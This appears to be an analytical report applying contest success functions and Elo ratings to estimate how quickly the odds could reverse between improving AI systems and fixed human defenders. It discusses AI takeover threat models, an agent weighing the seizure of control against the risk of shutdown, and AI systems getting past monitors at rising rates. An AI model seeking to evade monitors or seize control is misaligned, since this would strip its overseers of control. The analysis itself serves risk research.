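# How steeply outcomes depend on relative strength in contests between AI systems and human defenders

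## The argument from smooth growth to a sudden reversal

AI systems get a little better with every release, while the people who oversee them and the software that protects computers from intrusion change more slowly. Suppose an AI system acted against human wishes, or people used AI to attack others. Early in this progress, the defenders would almost certainly win. If AI kept improving and the defences did not, the defenders would at some point almost certainly lose. It is less clear whether the odds would shift over decades or reverse within a year or two.

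Economists and military theorists have developed theories of contests, in which two or more sides spend effort or resources to win something. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, counts military combat, election campaigns, lawsuits and sibling rivalry as contests. In this report, the attacker is the side trying to break through, either an AI system acting against human wishes or people using AI to attack. The defender includes all the people, institutions and tools, including trusted AI, that oversee AI systems or protect computers and society. Strength is whatever a side brings that affects the result, such as skill, numbers, money or computing power.

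A contest success function is a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the strengths of both sides. The textbook *An Introduction to Contests* explains that it can also give each side's share of a divisible prize. In AI policy research, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses these functions to define the balance between offence and defence in invasions and cyberattacks.

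Many of these functions form an S-shaped curve when the attacker's chance of winning is plotted against its strength relative to the defender's. The curve is almost flat near zero on the left, because a very weak attacker who becomes slightly stronger still almost always loses. It climbs in the middle and flattens again just below certainty on the right. Parity is the point where both sides have an even chance of winning. It need not be the point of equal strength, since a defender behind a wall can hold off a stronger force. The curve's steepness is how fast it climbs around parity.

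### Four premises

The argument that gradual progress leads to a sudden reversal has four premises:

1. The kind of AI strength that matters in the contest grows smoothly.
2. Human defence stays roughly fixed.
3. The outcome depends steeply on relative strength.
4. A contest for something large actually takes place.

If all four hold, the odds reverse in a short time, even though nothing about the AI systems changes abruptly. An informal version of this argument appeared in early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, in *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*. Its thought experiment is an AI system that gains one IQ point a day. Although the gain is gradual, the system would go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them in a fairly short time.

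The post argued against a common and more comforting inference from the same facts. Collier drew this inference in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier argued that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is also fast, people will have more than one shot at getting safety right, and found the book's certainty of doom very hard to believe without some radical discontinuity. The post's four premises imply that continuous progress may not give people repeated chances, because the path through the middle of the curve may be short even though it is continuous.

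This illustration is easy to confuse with one that Yudkowsky and Soares give in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement. They point to nuclear fission, where adding a little uranium raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above, and a reaction that used to die out now grows rapidly. That is a feedback loop, in which the process itself accelerates. The contest argument doesn't need a feedback loop, because who would win can change quickly even if AI strength rises at the same rate throughout.

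Trend lines are the obvious evidence for the first premise, but they are harder to interpret than they look. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen roughly linearly. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on two vertical scales, neither of which measures capability itself. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) had already made the basic point that the logarithm of anything that grows exponentially grows in a straight line.

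The choice of scale also affects the third premise. If a scale divides the same range of AI strength into twice as many units, AI gains twice as many units a month, but each unit raises its chance of winning by half as much. Only the product of the two, which is how far the odds move per month, is the same on every scale. So knowing only that AI is improving exponentially, or only that contests of this kind are steep, tells us little about a reversal.

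Elo ratings, which are used in chess, avoid the problem because the difference between two ratings corresponds to the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. But ratings are calculated from records of many matches, and no such record exists for AI systems against whole societies. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, did guess at ratings for nations at war.

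Testing the second premise would require records over time of how quickly organisations repair software flaws, how often monitors catch misbehaviour, and how much AI helps the defending side. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in the comments under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people will have AI assistance too as AI improves. This is a serious objection to the assumption that the defence stays literally fixed, but a weaker one to the argument as a whole. If the defence grows at half the attacker's steady rate, the reversal still happens but takes twice as long, whereas a defence that grows as fast as the attacker prevents it.

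Evidence on how steeply outcomes depend on relative strength has to come from contests in which someone measured the strength of both sides. Battles, board games and experiments in which weaker AI models supervise stronger ones meet this condition, but they are proxies for contests between AI systems and human defenders.

The fourth premise is partly about motives. People attack computer systems every day, so the premise is not in doubt for small prizes. For large ones, the survey *Economics of Conflict* notes that open conflict need not occur, since arms also serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI agent that can either continue its task, at some risk that humans shut it down, or accept a one-time loss to try to seize control. If the agent's goals attach no penalty to harming people,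 only that loss counts against trying. Adding such a penalty makes confrontation a much worse option for the agent. The premise therefore depends as directly on the goals AI systems are trained to have as on their capabilities.

### All-or-nothing scores and all-or-nothing outcomes

Machine learning researchers have long disputed whether smooth progress produces sudden results. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. Some safety researchers worried that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

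In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute most of the apparent sudden jumps in language models' abilities to scoring methods that make steady improvement look abrupt. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that language models produce) and gets credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 99% per token, that rises to about 90%.

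"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, the jump disappeared if the same outputs were scored by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. Larger test sets showed that the small models performed above chance, but were right too rarely for a short test to detect. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Giving credit only when a network labelled every image in a set correctly also produced a jump in image classifiers. The paper concludes that the reported emergent abilities were probably an artefact of how they were measured, though it does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

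Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care most about the all-or-nothing score. For example, a model asked for 15 + 23 should answer 38, and Wei argued that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance still jumped under more lenient scoring.

Later work has largely supported Wei on the second point. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), rescored two exam-style benchmarks with continuous measures and found the same tipping point. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that differed only in their random starting point. Results on some tasks fell into two clusters, success and failure, and the odds of success shifted gradually as models grew. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly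 from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces abrupt gains during training to the moment when a small model learns an internal pattern that the task depends on. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others. Forecasting has also improved. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts the scores of a model family's largest members from smaller ones that received hints, using a curve that stays flat up to an emergence point and then follows an S. If some jumps are real, premise 1 is not quite true, but the defender would then face an even quicker reversal than smooth growth implies.

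Researchers can score a benchmark by partial credit instead of exact match, but in a conflict, whether a government loses control of its territory doesn't depend on the choice of metric. Schaeffer and colleagues' mechanism also supports the argument here, because an attack that needs ten steps to go right, with no retries, behaves just like the ten-token answer scored by exact match.

The fact that nobody can rescore a defeat does not establish premise 3, though, because an outcome can be all-or-nothing without its probability being steep. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail ability as the chance that a hidden, continuous score lands above a threshold. If the score hardly varies between attempts, a small improvement can move nearly all of them above the threshold. If luck makes the score vary widely, the chance of passing rises slowly, even though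 each attempt still either passes or fails. Poker and chess both produce winners and losers, but the better player wins far more reliably at chess. Premise 3 therefore still depends on how much luck a given contest involves.

Many losses are also partial. A break-in may expose only some records, or halt a factory for a day. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games in which rivals divide limited forces, compares the winner-take-all rule with a smoother one that gives each side a share of the prize equal to its share of the total investment. Under the smoother rule, a side that outspends its opponent two to one gets two thirds of the prize. The survey recommends this rule for problems such as cybersecurity investment, where partial rewards make sense.

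Barak raises the same objection to the idea of an AI takeover, arguing that treating it as a single event hides a great deal. He thinks the necessary abilities are likely to mature at different stages, and that people can learn from the many intermediate failures between a privacy leak and the death of everyone. Yudkowsky replies in the same thread that at some point on that path failure "kills the observer", and that even if progress to that point is continuous, safety methods still have to work beyond it without having been tested there.

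Barak's description seems to fit most of what attackers now do with AI better. Several steep curves with midpoints years apart add up to a gradual decline, which defenders can see and respond to. The objection is weaker if the midpoints are close together, and *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives a reason they might be: hacking, persuasion and AI research all improve with general ability. The post concedes that these abilities may not arrive together. Intermediate failures also don't determine what would happen in any final contest for control. They make it likelier that the defenders will have learned something before it, so they count mostly against premise 2.

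### Two meanings of "sharp"

People who argue about sudden change often mean different things by it. A reversal can be sharp in capability, meaning that a small gain in relative strength changes the odds greatly, or sharp in calendar time, meaning that the odds change greatly within a few months or years. Sharpness in capability depends only on steepness, while sharpness in calendar time also depends on how fast relative strength is growing. The natural measure of sharpness in calendar time is the 10-to-90 time, which is how long the attacker's chance of winning takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

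A change can be abrupt compared with the growth that led to it and still take many years. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* takes an example from Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic. Engines improved for some two centuries before they displaced the horse, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. That was abrupt relative to the engine's long history, but for anyone running a stable it took twenty years. In the post's much quicker second example, AI coding tools went from somewhat useful to revolutionary in nine months, between two Claude models of February and November 2025, though both labels are the author's impressions rather than measurements.

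A reversal can be sudden in either sense without a break in the trend of AI progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single advance represents, and finds no convincing argument for expecting a large one around the arrival of human-level AI. The winner could still change quickly, because AI strength may stay on trend while it crosses the steep part of the curve. The same group's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* bears more directly on calendar time. If AI systems built for single tasks have usually taken a long time to go from weak to expert human performance, a general system may too, and even a steep reversal would then take longer.

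Faster AI research, by contrast, would shorten the reversal. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says his best guess is that once AI fully automates its own research and development, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one. At that rate, a reversal that would have taken three years at today's pace would take between seven months and a year, even though outcomes would depend on relative strength exactly as steeply as before.

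## Formulas that turn relative strength into a chance of winning

Economists usually draw the S-shaped curve with one of two formulas. Gordon Tullock introduced the more popular one in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which firms or lobbies spend money to win a favour such as a monopoly. If A is the attacker's strength and D the defender's, the attacker's chance of winning, p, is

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

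The exponent m sets how steeply the chance of winning depends on relative strength. When m is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. An m above 1 raises the stronger side's chance above that share, and an m below 1 brings it closer to one half.

The attacker's odds (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are (A/D)^m. This is called the ratio form because only the ratio of the two strengths matters. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is m × ln(A/D), so each doubling of the attacker's relative strength adds m × ln 2 to the log-odds. Hirshleifer called m the mass effect parameter and later, in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), the decisiveness parameter.

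Depending on m, a side with twice its opponent's strength can be a slight favourite or a near-certain winner:

| Steepness m | Odds for a side twice as strong | Its chance of winning | Chance for a side 10% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.72 |

Even at m = 10, a side with a 10% lead loses more than one contest in four. That lead would give a 90% chance of winning only if m were about 23.

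As m grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, so the stronger side always wins and equally strong sides each have an even chance. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, identify this limit with the all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Economists have used this auction to model lobbying and patent races. Hirshleifer points out that the standard version of Lanchester's equations of combat also amounts to a step. As m falls towards zero, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, whatever their relative strength.

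### A chance of winning or a share of the prize

When p stands for a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning, the ratio form with m = 1 gives two thirds of the prize to a side that outspends its opponent two to one. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón gives the example of farmers and taxpayers lobbying over a policy, where p describes how close the final policy comes to what one side wants.

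The two readings give the same result on average, so the difference doesn't matter to a contestant who cares only about averages. It matters a lot to a defender in a single contest, because a tenth of a divisible prize is still something, while a one-in-ten chance at an indivisible prize will probably leave the defender with nothing. The readings also require different evidence, since one contest is enough to observe a share but estimating a probability takes many.

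Some contests end without a winner. Jia and colleagues describe versions of the formula that allow for draws by adding a constant to the denominator. The constant works like the strength of a third contestant, nature, whose wins count as draws. If nature and the two sides are all equally strong, each side has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the chance of a draw is also one in three. A draw is as good as a win for a defender who only needs to hold out, so the defender would survive two times in three despite being no stronger than the attacker.

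### The difference form

Hirshleifer argued in 1989 that economists had neglected a second family of formulas, in which the outcome depends on how far apart the two strengths are:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − A)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and k is the steepness. The log-odds are k × (A − D), so each one-unit increase in A − D raises them by k, however strong the two sides already are.

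Suppose an attacker with a strength of 110 faces a defender with 100, and then both become ten times stronger. The ratio form with m = 3 gives the attacker a 0.57 chance of winning in both contests, because the ratio hasn't changed. The difference form with k = 0.04 gives 0.60 in the first contest and 0.98 in the second. So if AI attackers and human defenders kept growing by the same factor, an attacker with a small proportional lead would become almost certain to win under the difference form, while the odds would stay the same under the ratio form.

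Hirshleifer wanted the difference form partly because, under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything. In practice, a country that surrenders usually keeps something, since even an unopposed victor has to find and extract the spoils. Under the difference form with k = 0.02, a side that puts up no resistance to a strength of 100 still gets a share of about 0.12. This makes one-sided submission a reasonable choice in some conflicts.

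The other reason is that the difference form fits accounts of military practice. According to Ewerhart, who has studied Hirshleifer's formula as a model of military conflict, these accounts suggest that each additional unit of force should help more than the last while a side is outnumbered, and less once it is ahead. In the ratio form with m = 3, by contrast, an attacker facing a strength of 100 reaches diminishing returns at a strength of about 79, when its chance of winning is only one third. If m is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start.

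This second argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of axis. If each step along the axis doubles strength, the ratio form also rises fastest where the two sides are equally strong.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit clashes under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He expected the difference form to fit better where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted. Computer security seems closer to the second case, because offline backups give an organisation a refuge and neither side knows all the flaws in the software.

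A small change lets the ratio form represent refuges too, though, so they don't settle which formula to use. *Contest success functions with luck* (Yu, 2025) adds a constant to each side's term, so that a side has some chance even with no effort. Yu calls this constant luck, though it works more like a head start. If both constants and the exponent are 1, strengths of 2 and 1 give odds of 3 to 2, and doubling both strengths changes the odds to 5 to 3. With further doubling, the head start matters less and the odds approach the 2 to 1 of the ordinary ratio form.

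### Where steepness comes from

Both formulas follow from a simple model that Jia and Skaperdas (2011) apply to battles in *Technologies of Conflict*. Each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random luck factor, and the better performance wins. A side with half its opponent's strength therefore wins only when its luck is more than twice as good. The less luck varies, the less often this happens, and the more steeply the chance of winning depends on relative strength. If the weaker side wins one time in three, m is 1. If it wins one time in nine, m is 3, and if it wins about once in a thousand contests, m is 10.

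If the luck factor follows the inverse exponential distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve, the result is exactly the ratio form. With more than two contestants, no other distribution gives that result. With two, Jia and colleagues note, the simpler exponential distribution also produces the ratio form with m = 1. If luck adds to strength instead of multiplying it, the extreme value distribution produces the difference form. Normally distributed luck produces the probit, a very similar S-curve with no simple formula. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a ratio form in strength is a difference form in the logarithm of strength, with k equal to m.

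Some contests produce the ratio form without any assumption about how luck is distributed. Suppose the attacker, with strength A, draws A random numbers, the defender, with strength D, draws D numbers from the same source, and the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the attacker's chance of winning is A / (A + D), which is the ratio form with m = 1. Jia and colleagues describe an economic model of innovation with the same structure, in which firms pay for experiments and the firm with the best design gets the patent.

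*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used the toy model of random draws to describe AI systems trained to play the board game Hex. A system with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two thirds of the time, as the toy model predicts. If more computing power only let an AI attacker make more attempts of the same quality, and the best single attempt decided the outcome, its chance of winning would therefore rise fairly gradually. A steeper rise would require the attempts themselves to improve, or some other mechanism.

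Economists have also derived the formulas from axioms, general conditions that a contest might reasonably meet. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed which conditions lead to which formula. Corchón's survey sets them out:

- Any effort at all brings some chance of winning.
- A contestant's chance rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals' efforts.
- Only efforts count, so two contestants who swap efforts also swap chances.
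- The efforts of anyone who stays out of the contest make no difference.
- If one contestant drops out, the relative chances of the others stay the same.

Together these conditions mean that a contestant's chance is its own impact divided by everyone's total impact, where impact is some rising function of effort. The exact formula depends on one further condition. It is the ratio form if multiplying all efforts by the same number never changes the chances, and the difference form if adding the same amount to all efforts never changes them. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of these two conditions, so the ratio and difference forms are not the only options.

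Corchón finds the condition about dropouts debatable. In his example, a league has three teams. Team 1 does better than Team 2 in their own matches, and Team 2 always beats Team 3. Half the time Team 3 beats Team 1 twice and Team 2 wins the league. The other half, Team 1 beats Team 3 twice and wins the league. If Team 3 withdraws, Team 1 always wins, so the withdrawal of a team that never comes first changes the relative chances of the other two. The problem does not arise with only one attacker and one defender, but it could if several AI developers, governments and criminal groups were fighting at once.

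The axioms are mainly useful for showing what a modeller has assumed. Anyone who uses the ratio form for AI has assumed that ten AI agents have the same chance of beating ten security engineers as ten thousand agents have of beating ten thousand engineers. The axioms don't determine how large m is, which can only be estimated from evidence about the particular kind of contest.

### A defender's advantage

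In both formulas as they stand, equal strengths mean equal chances. Jia and Skaperdas note that a defender typically, though not always, has an edge, and allow for it by multiplying each side's term by a coefficient. With a for the attacker and d for the defender, the attacker's odds become

(a/d) × (A/D)^m

With m = 3, a = 1 and d = 8, the attacker's chance of winning at equal strength is 1 in 9, or 0.11. Its chance reaches 0.5 when it is twice as strong as the defender and 0.89 when it is four times as strong. Without the defender's advantage, its chance would be 0.5 at equal strength and 0.89 at twice the defender's strength. In both cases, doubling the attacker's strength from the point of parity raises its chance from 0.5 to 0.89. A larger defender's advantage would therefore delay a reversal without making it more gradual.

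A fixed coefficient moves parity less in a steeper contest, where m is higher. With a coefficient of 8, the attacker must be eight times as strong as the defender to reach parity when m is 1, but only about 1.23 times as strong when m is 10. Hirshleifer suggests multiplying strength itself before applying the exponent. If a fortress makes each defender as effective as two, the attacker then needs twice the defender's strength for parity, whatever m is. An estimate of a defender's advantage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies before or after the exponent.

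### Elo ratings as a contest formula

Chess players already use the ratio form in another notation. The Elo formula gives a player with rating R₁ the following expected score against a player with rating R₂:

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so in games without draws it is the chance of winning. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64, a 200-point lead 0.76, and a 400-point lead 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

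*Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Seven, 2026) rewrites the Elo formula by giving a player rated R a strength of 10^(R/400). A player's expected score is then their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, which is the ratio form with m = 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points to their rating. The Elo formula is also a difference form, with k of about 0.0058 per rating point, because it depends only on the gap between the two ratings.

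Much of the Elo scale is convention. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) defines a rating as a multiple of the logarithm of strength plus a constant, where the multiplier is usually 400 and the constant 1500. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) recounts that Arpad Elo originally assumed normally distributed performances. The formula used today corresponds instead to luck that follows an extreme-value distribution. *ArtifactArena* (2026) applies the scale to things that AI models have built, rating them from their wins, draws and losses against one another. It fixes the average rating at 1000, because the results determine only the gaps between ratings.

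Like the other formulas, Elo assumes that one number can represent a contestant's strength. Seven gives a hypothetical example in which no such number exists. Three chess players each have ratings of 2800, 2400 and 2000 across three speeds of play, but each player is strongest at a different speed. If the speed of each game is chosen at random, the first player beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 61% of the time. AI systems also have very uneven skills. A system that could outwit its overseers in code might lose to them in a courtroom, so its relative strength would depend on where the contest took place.

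### Steep per unit of what?

The exponent m has meaning only once the scale for measuring strength is fixed. Squaring the measure of strength, for example, halves the steepness m without changing the contest. If a side with twice its opponent's strength has a 0.89 chance of winning, m is 3. On the squared scale, the same side is four times as strong as its opponent and its chance is still 0.89, so m is 1.5.

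Changing the currency unit, by contrast, leaves m as it was, because counting in euros instead of cents divides both strengths by a hundred. In the difference form, k has to change whenever the unit does, and Corchón notes the same dependence on units in other formulas built on differences. Corchón adds that the idea of a unit is less clear when effort means attention or the quality of work, as strength often would in a contest with an AI system.

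Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained many versions of AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself, on Connect Four and Pentago, then calculated Elo ratings from matches between them. For Connect Four, m was about 0.88 when strength was measured as the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network), so a system with twice its opponent's parameters would win about 65% of the time. When strength was measured as training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, m was 0.55, so a system with twice the compute would win about 59% of the time. If strength is measured as Bradley–Terry strength, m is 1 by definition.

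The exponent can differ between games even when strength is measured in the same unit. Neumann and Gros found almost identical exponents for Pentago, but calculated an exponent of about 1.3 in compute from Jones's results for Hex, and could not explain why it was so much higher. The exponent can also change as players improve. In Connect Four, extra parameters stopped helping once a system came within about ten Elo points of perfect play. Steepness measured among weak systems may therefore be a poor predictor of steepness among strong ones, at least in contests where performance has a ceiling.

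Measures with a ceiling cause a related problem. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether cheap AI models will catch up with the most expensive ones can depend on the measure. On any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually closes. But if we count how many times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, the expensive models keep pulling ahead.

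Suppose an attacker's odds of success rise tenfold when its accuracy goes from 90% to 99%. If we measure strength as the inverse of the error rate, strength also rises tenfold, so m is 1. If we measure it as accuracy, strength rises by only a tenth, so m is about 24 and the same contest appears much steeper.

A claim that contests between AI systems and human defenders are steep therefore needs to specify a unit, such as each doubling of training compute. For example, if the attacker's odds grow tenfold with each doubling, m is about 3.3. Using that figure to predict outcomes requires a forecast of compute, not of benchmark scores. Similarly, an exponent estimated from the number of soldiers in battles cannot be applied to AI without some way to convert soldiers into compute, and nobody has one.

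## How long the odds take to reverse when strength grows steadily

To turn steepness into a length of time, we also need to know how fast each side grows. The simplest assumption is compound growth, in which strength rises by the same percentage every month. If the attacker grows at rate gA and the defender at rate gD, then after time t their strengths are

A = A₀ × exp(gA × t)

D = D₀ × exp(gD × t)

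where A₀ and D₀ are the strengths at the start. In the ratio form, the attacker's log-odds are m × ln(A/D), which now becomes

log-odds = m × ln(A₀/D₀) + m × (gA − gD) × t

This is a straight line with a slope of m × (gA − gD). A 10% chance of winning means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.197. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of +2.197. The line has to climb 4.39 to get from one to the other, so

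10-to-90 time = 4.39 / (m × (gA − gD))

The starting strengths do not appear in this formula. An attacker that starts weaker takes longer to reach a 10% chance, but from there it gets to 90% just as quickly.

If the defence is fixed, gD is zero, so each doubling of the attacker's strength adds m × 0.69 to the log-odds, and the reversal takes 6.3/m doublings. The table applies this to an attacker whose strength doubles every six months, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate.

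| Steepness m | Attacker's growth between 10% and 90% | Doublings | 10-to-90 time, fixed defence | 10-to-90 time, defence growing half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 times | 6.3 | 38 months | 76 months |
| 3 | 4.3 times | 2.1 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 0.6 | 4 months | 8 months |

If the defence grows half as fast as the attacker, the slope of the line halves and the odds take twice as long to reverse. If it grows nine tenths as fast, reversal takes ten times as long as with a fixed defence, or more than ten years at m = 3. If it grows as fast as the attacker, the slope is zero and the odds do not change.

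The reversal slows down only if the defenders' strength keeps growing. If their strength doubles once and then stays constant, parity comes six months later, but the odds reverse just as quickly.

Steep contests also give less warning. A year before it reaches even odds, an attacker whose strength doubles every six months has a quarter of the strength it needs. Its chance of winning is then 20% if m is 1, 1.5% if m is 3, and about one in a million if m is 10. People who judged the danger by how often attacks succeeded would see many successes in the flattest of these contests and almost certainly none in the steepest. Barak's hope that people will learn from intermediate failures is therefore much better founded if contests are flat.

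The 10% and 90% marks are a common convention in research on how technologies spread. Levinson, in *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (2026), shows that other rules for dating the middle of an S-curve amount to choosing different percentages. A rule based on where the slope changes fastest gives about 21% and 79%. Extending the tangent at the midpoint until it meets the floor and the ceiling gives about 12% and 88%. At m = 3, the reversal would take 13 months between 10% and 90%, 12 by the tangent rule, and 8 by the slope rule. It would take 27 months from 1% to 99%, which may be the more useful figure for anyone defending something irreplaceable.

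### When the gap in strength decides the outcome

In the difference form, the log-odds are k × (A − D). Hirshleifer plotted this curve for an opponent with a strength of 100, using several values of k. When k is 0.04, one of the values he used, the attacker has a 10% chance when it is 55 units behind and a 90% chance when it is 55 units ahead. It has to gain 110 units to go from the first to the second, however strong the defender is.

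Under compound growth, the time the odds take to reverse depends on how strong the two sides are when they meet. Against a fixed defence of 100, the attacker has to grow from 45 to 155, or about 1.8 doublings. Against a fixed defence of 1,000, it has to grow from 945 to 1,055, or about 0.16 doublings. If the attacker doubles every six months, the reversal takes about eleven months when the defence is 100 and four weeks when it is 1,000.

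This happens because the same percentage growth adds more units to a larger strength. Growth of 10% adds 10 units to an attacker with a strength of 100, but 100 units to one with a strength of 1,000, which is nearly enough to reverse the odds. Close to parity, the difference form behaves like a ratio form with m equal to k × D, which is 4 when the strengths are near 100 and 40 when they are near 1,000.

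The effect of a stronger defence therefore depends on the form. Suppose the defenders raise their strength from 100 to 1,000 and then stop. In both forms, this delays parity by 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months. In the ratio form, the reversal still takes just as long. In the difference form, it takes one month instead of eleven, so the defenders keep their advantage for longer but lose it more suddenly.

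Under the difference form, equal growth also helps a defender who is already ahead. An attacker with a strength of 90 against a defender with 100 has a 40% chance of winning, which falls to 4% once both strengths have doubled three times.

These results also depend on compound growth. If the attacker gains a constant number of units each month instead, the difference form gives the same 10-to-90 time at every level of strength, while the ratio form gives longer times in contests between stronger sides:

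| Formula, and the fixed defence's strength | Attacker doubles every six months | Attacker gains 10 units a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 3, defence of 100 | 13 months | 16 months |
| Ratio form, m = 3, defence of 1,000 | 13 months | 160 months |
| Difference form, k = 0.04, defence of 100 | 11 months | 11 months |
| Difference form, k = 0.04, defence of 1,000 | 1 month | 11 months |

The odds take from one month to more than thirteen years to reverse, even though in every case the attacker's strength grows smoothly, the defence stays fixed and the curve is S-shaped. Anyone who predicts a sudden reversal on these grounds has to justify both the formula relating strength to odds and the pattern of growth.

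### Timing a reversal without measuring strength

The number of months a reversal takes does not depend on the scale used to measure strength, although the steepness m does. Squaring the measure of strength, for example, halves m but also halves the attacker's doubling time, so the reversal takes twice as many doublings, each half as long.

This works only if the steepness and the growth rate are measured on the same scale. In Neumann and Gros's Connect Four experiments, the exponent m was 0.88 for parameters and 0.55 for training compute. If compute doubled every six months, the compute exponent would give a 10-to-90 time of 69 months. Using the parameter exponent by mistake would give 43 months.

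A record of win rates over time is enough to estimate how long the odds take to reverse, without any scale of strength. Suppose an AI system gets past a certain set of monitors in 10% of trials, and a year later its successor gets past the same monitors in 25%. The odds have tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3. Reversing the original odds to 9:1, a 90% success rate, requires an 81-fold increase, or four triplings. If the odds keep tripling every year, the reversal takes four years from the first trials.

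Two measurements cannot show whether the odds will keep tripling. If growth is compound, they will under the ratio form, and the next year's system should succeed in 50% of trials. Under the difference form, the log-odds rise faster each year, so the success rate should be above 50%. A third measurement would help to tell the two forms apart if there were enough trials and nobody had changed the monitors.

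With k = 0.04 and a fixed defence of 1,000, an attacker whose strength doubles every six months has about two chances in a billion of winning a contest held six months before parity. It would fail every test until the last few weeks before parity, so there would be no earlier successes to extrapolate from.

### Kokotajlo's ratings for nations

Nobody can run repeated trials of an attack on a whole society, so Kokotajlo turned to history in the 2019 essay that included guesses at Elo ratings for nations. The essay responded to people who thought gradual AI progress would keep any one project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take over the world. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still estimated at least a 30% chance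 that a single AI project or AI system would be able to gain such an advantage.

The essay's ratings are guesses about who would have beaten whom. Kokotajlo put the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo also estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, and claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state was at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier.

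Most of the support for this claim comes from weapons. According to Kokotajlo, one iron-hulled steamship of 1860 could defeat all the ships in the best fleets of 1850 together. Fighter planes would be limited only by their ammunition against planes 30 years older. But superiority in a single engagement does not settle a war. An army from 1939 would have needed fuel and spare parts that the industry of 1910 might not have been able to make.

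Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning takes a gain of about 763 Elo points. Taken at face value, the claim implies that this takes roughly 57 years at 400 points in 30 years, or about 13 points a year, and between 0.6 and 6 years if strength grows 10 to 100 times faster.

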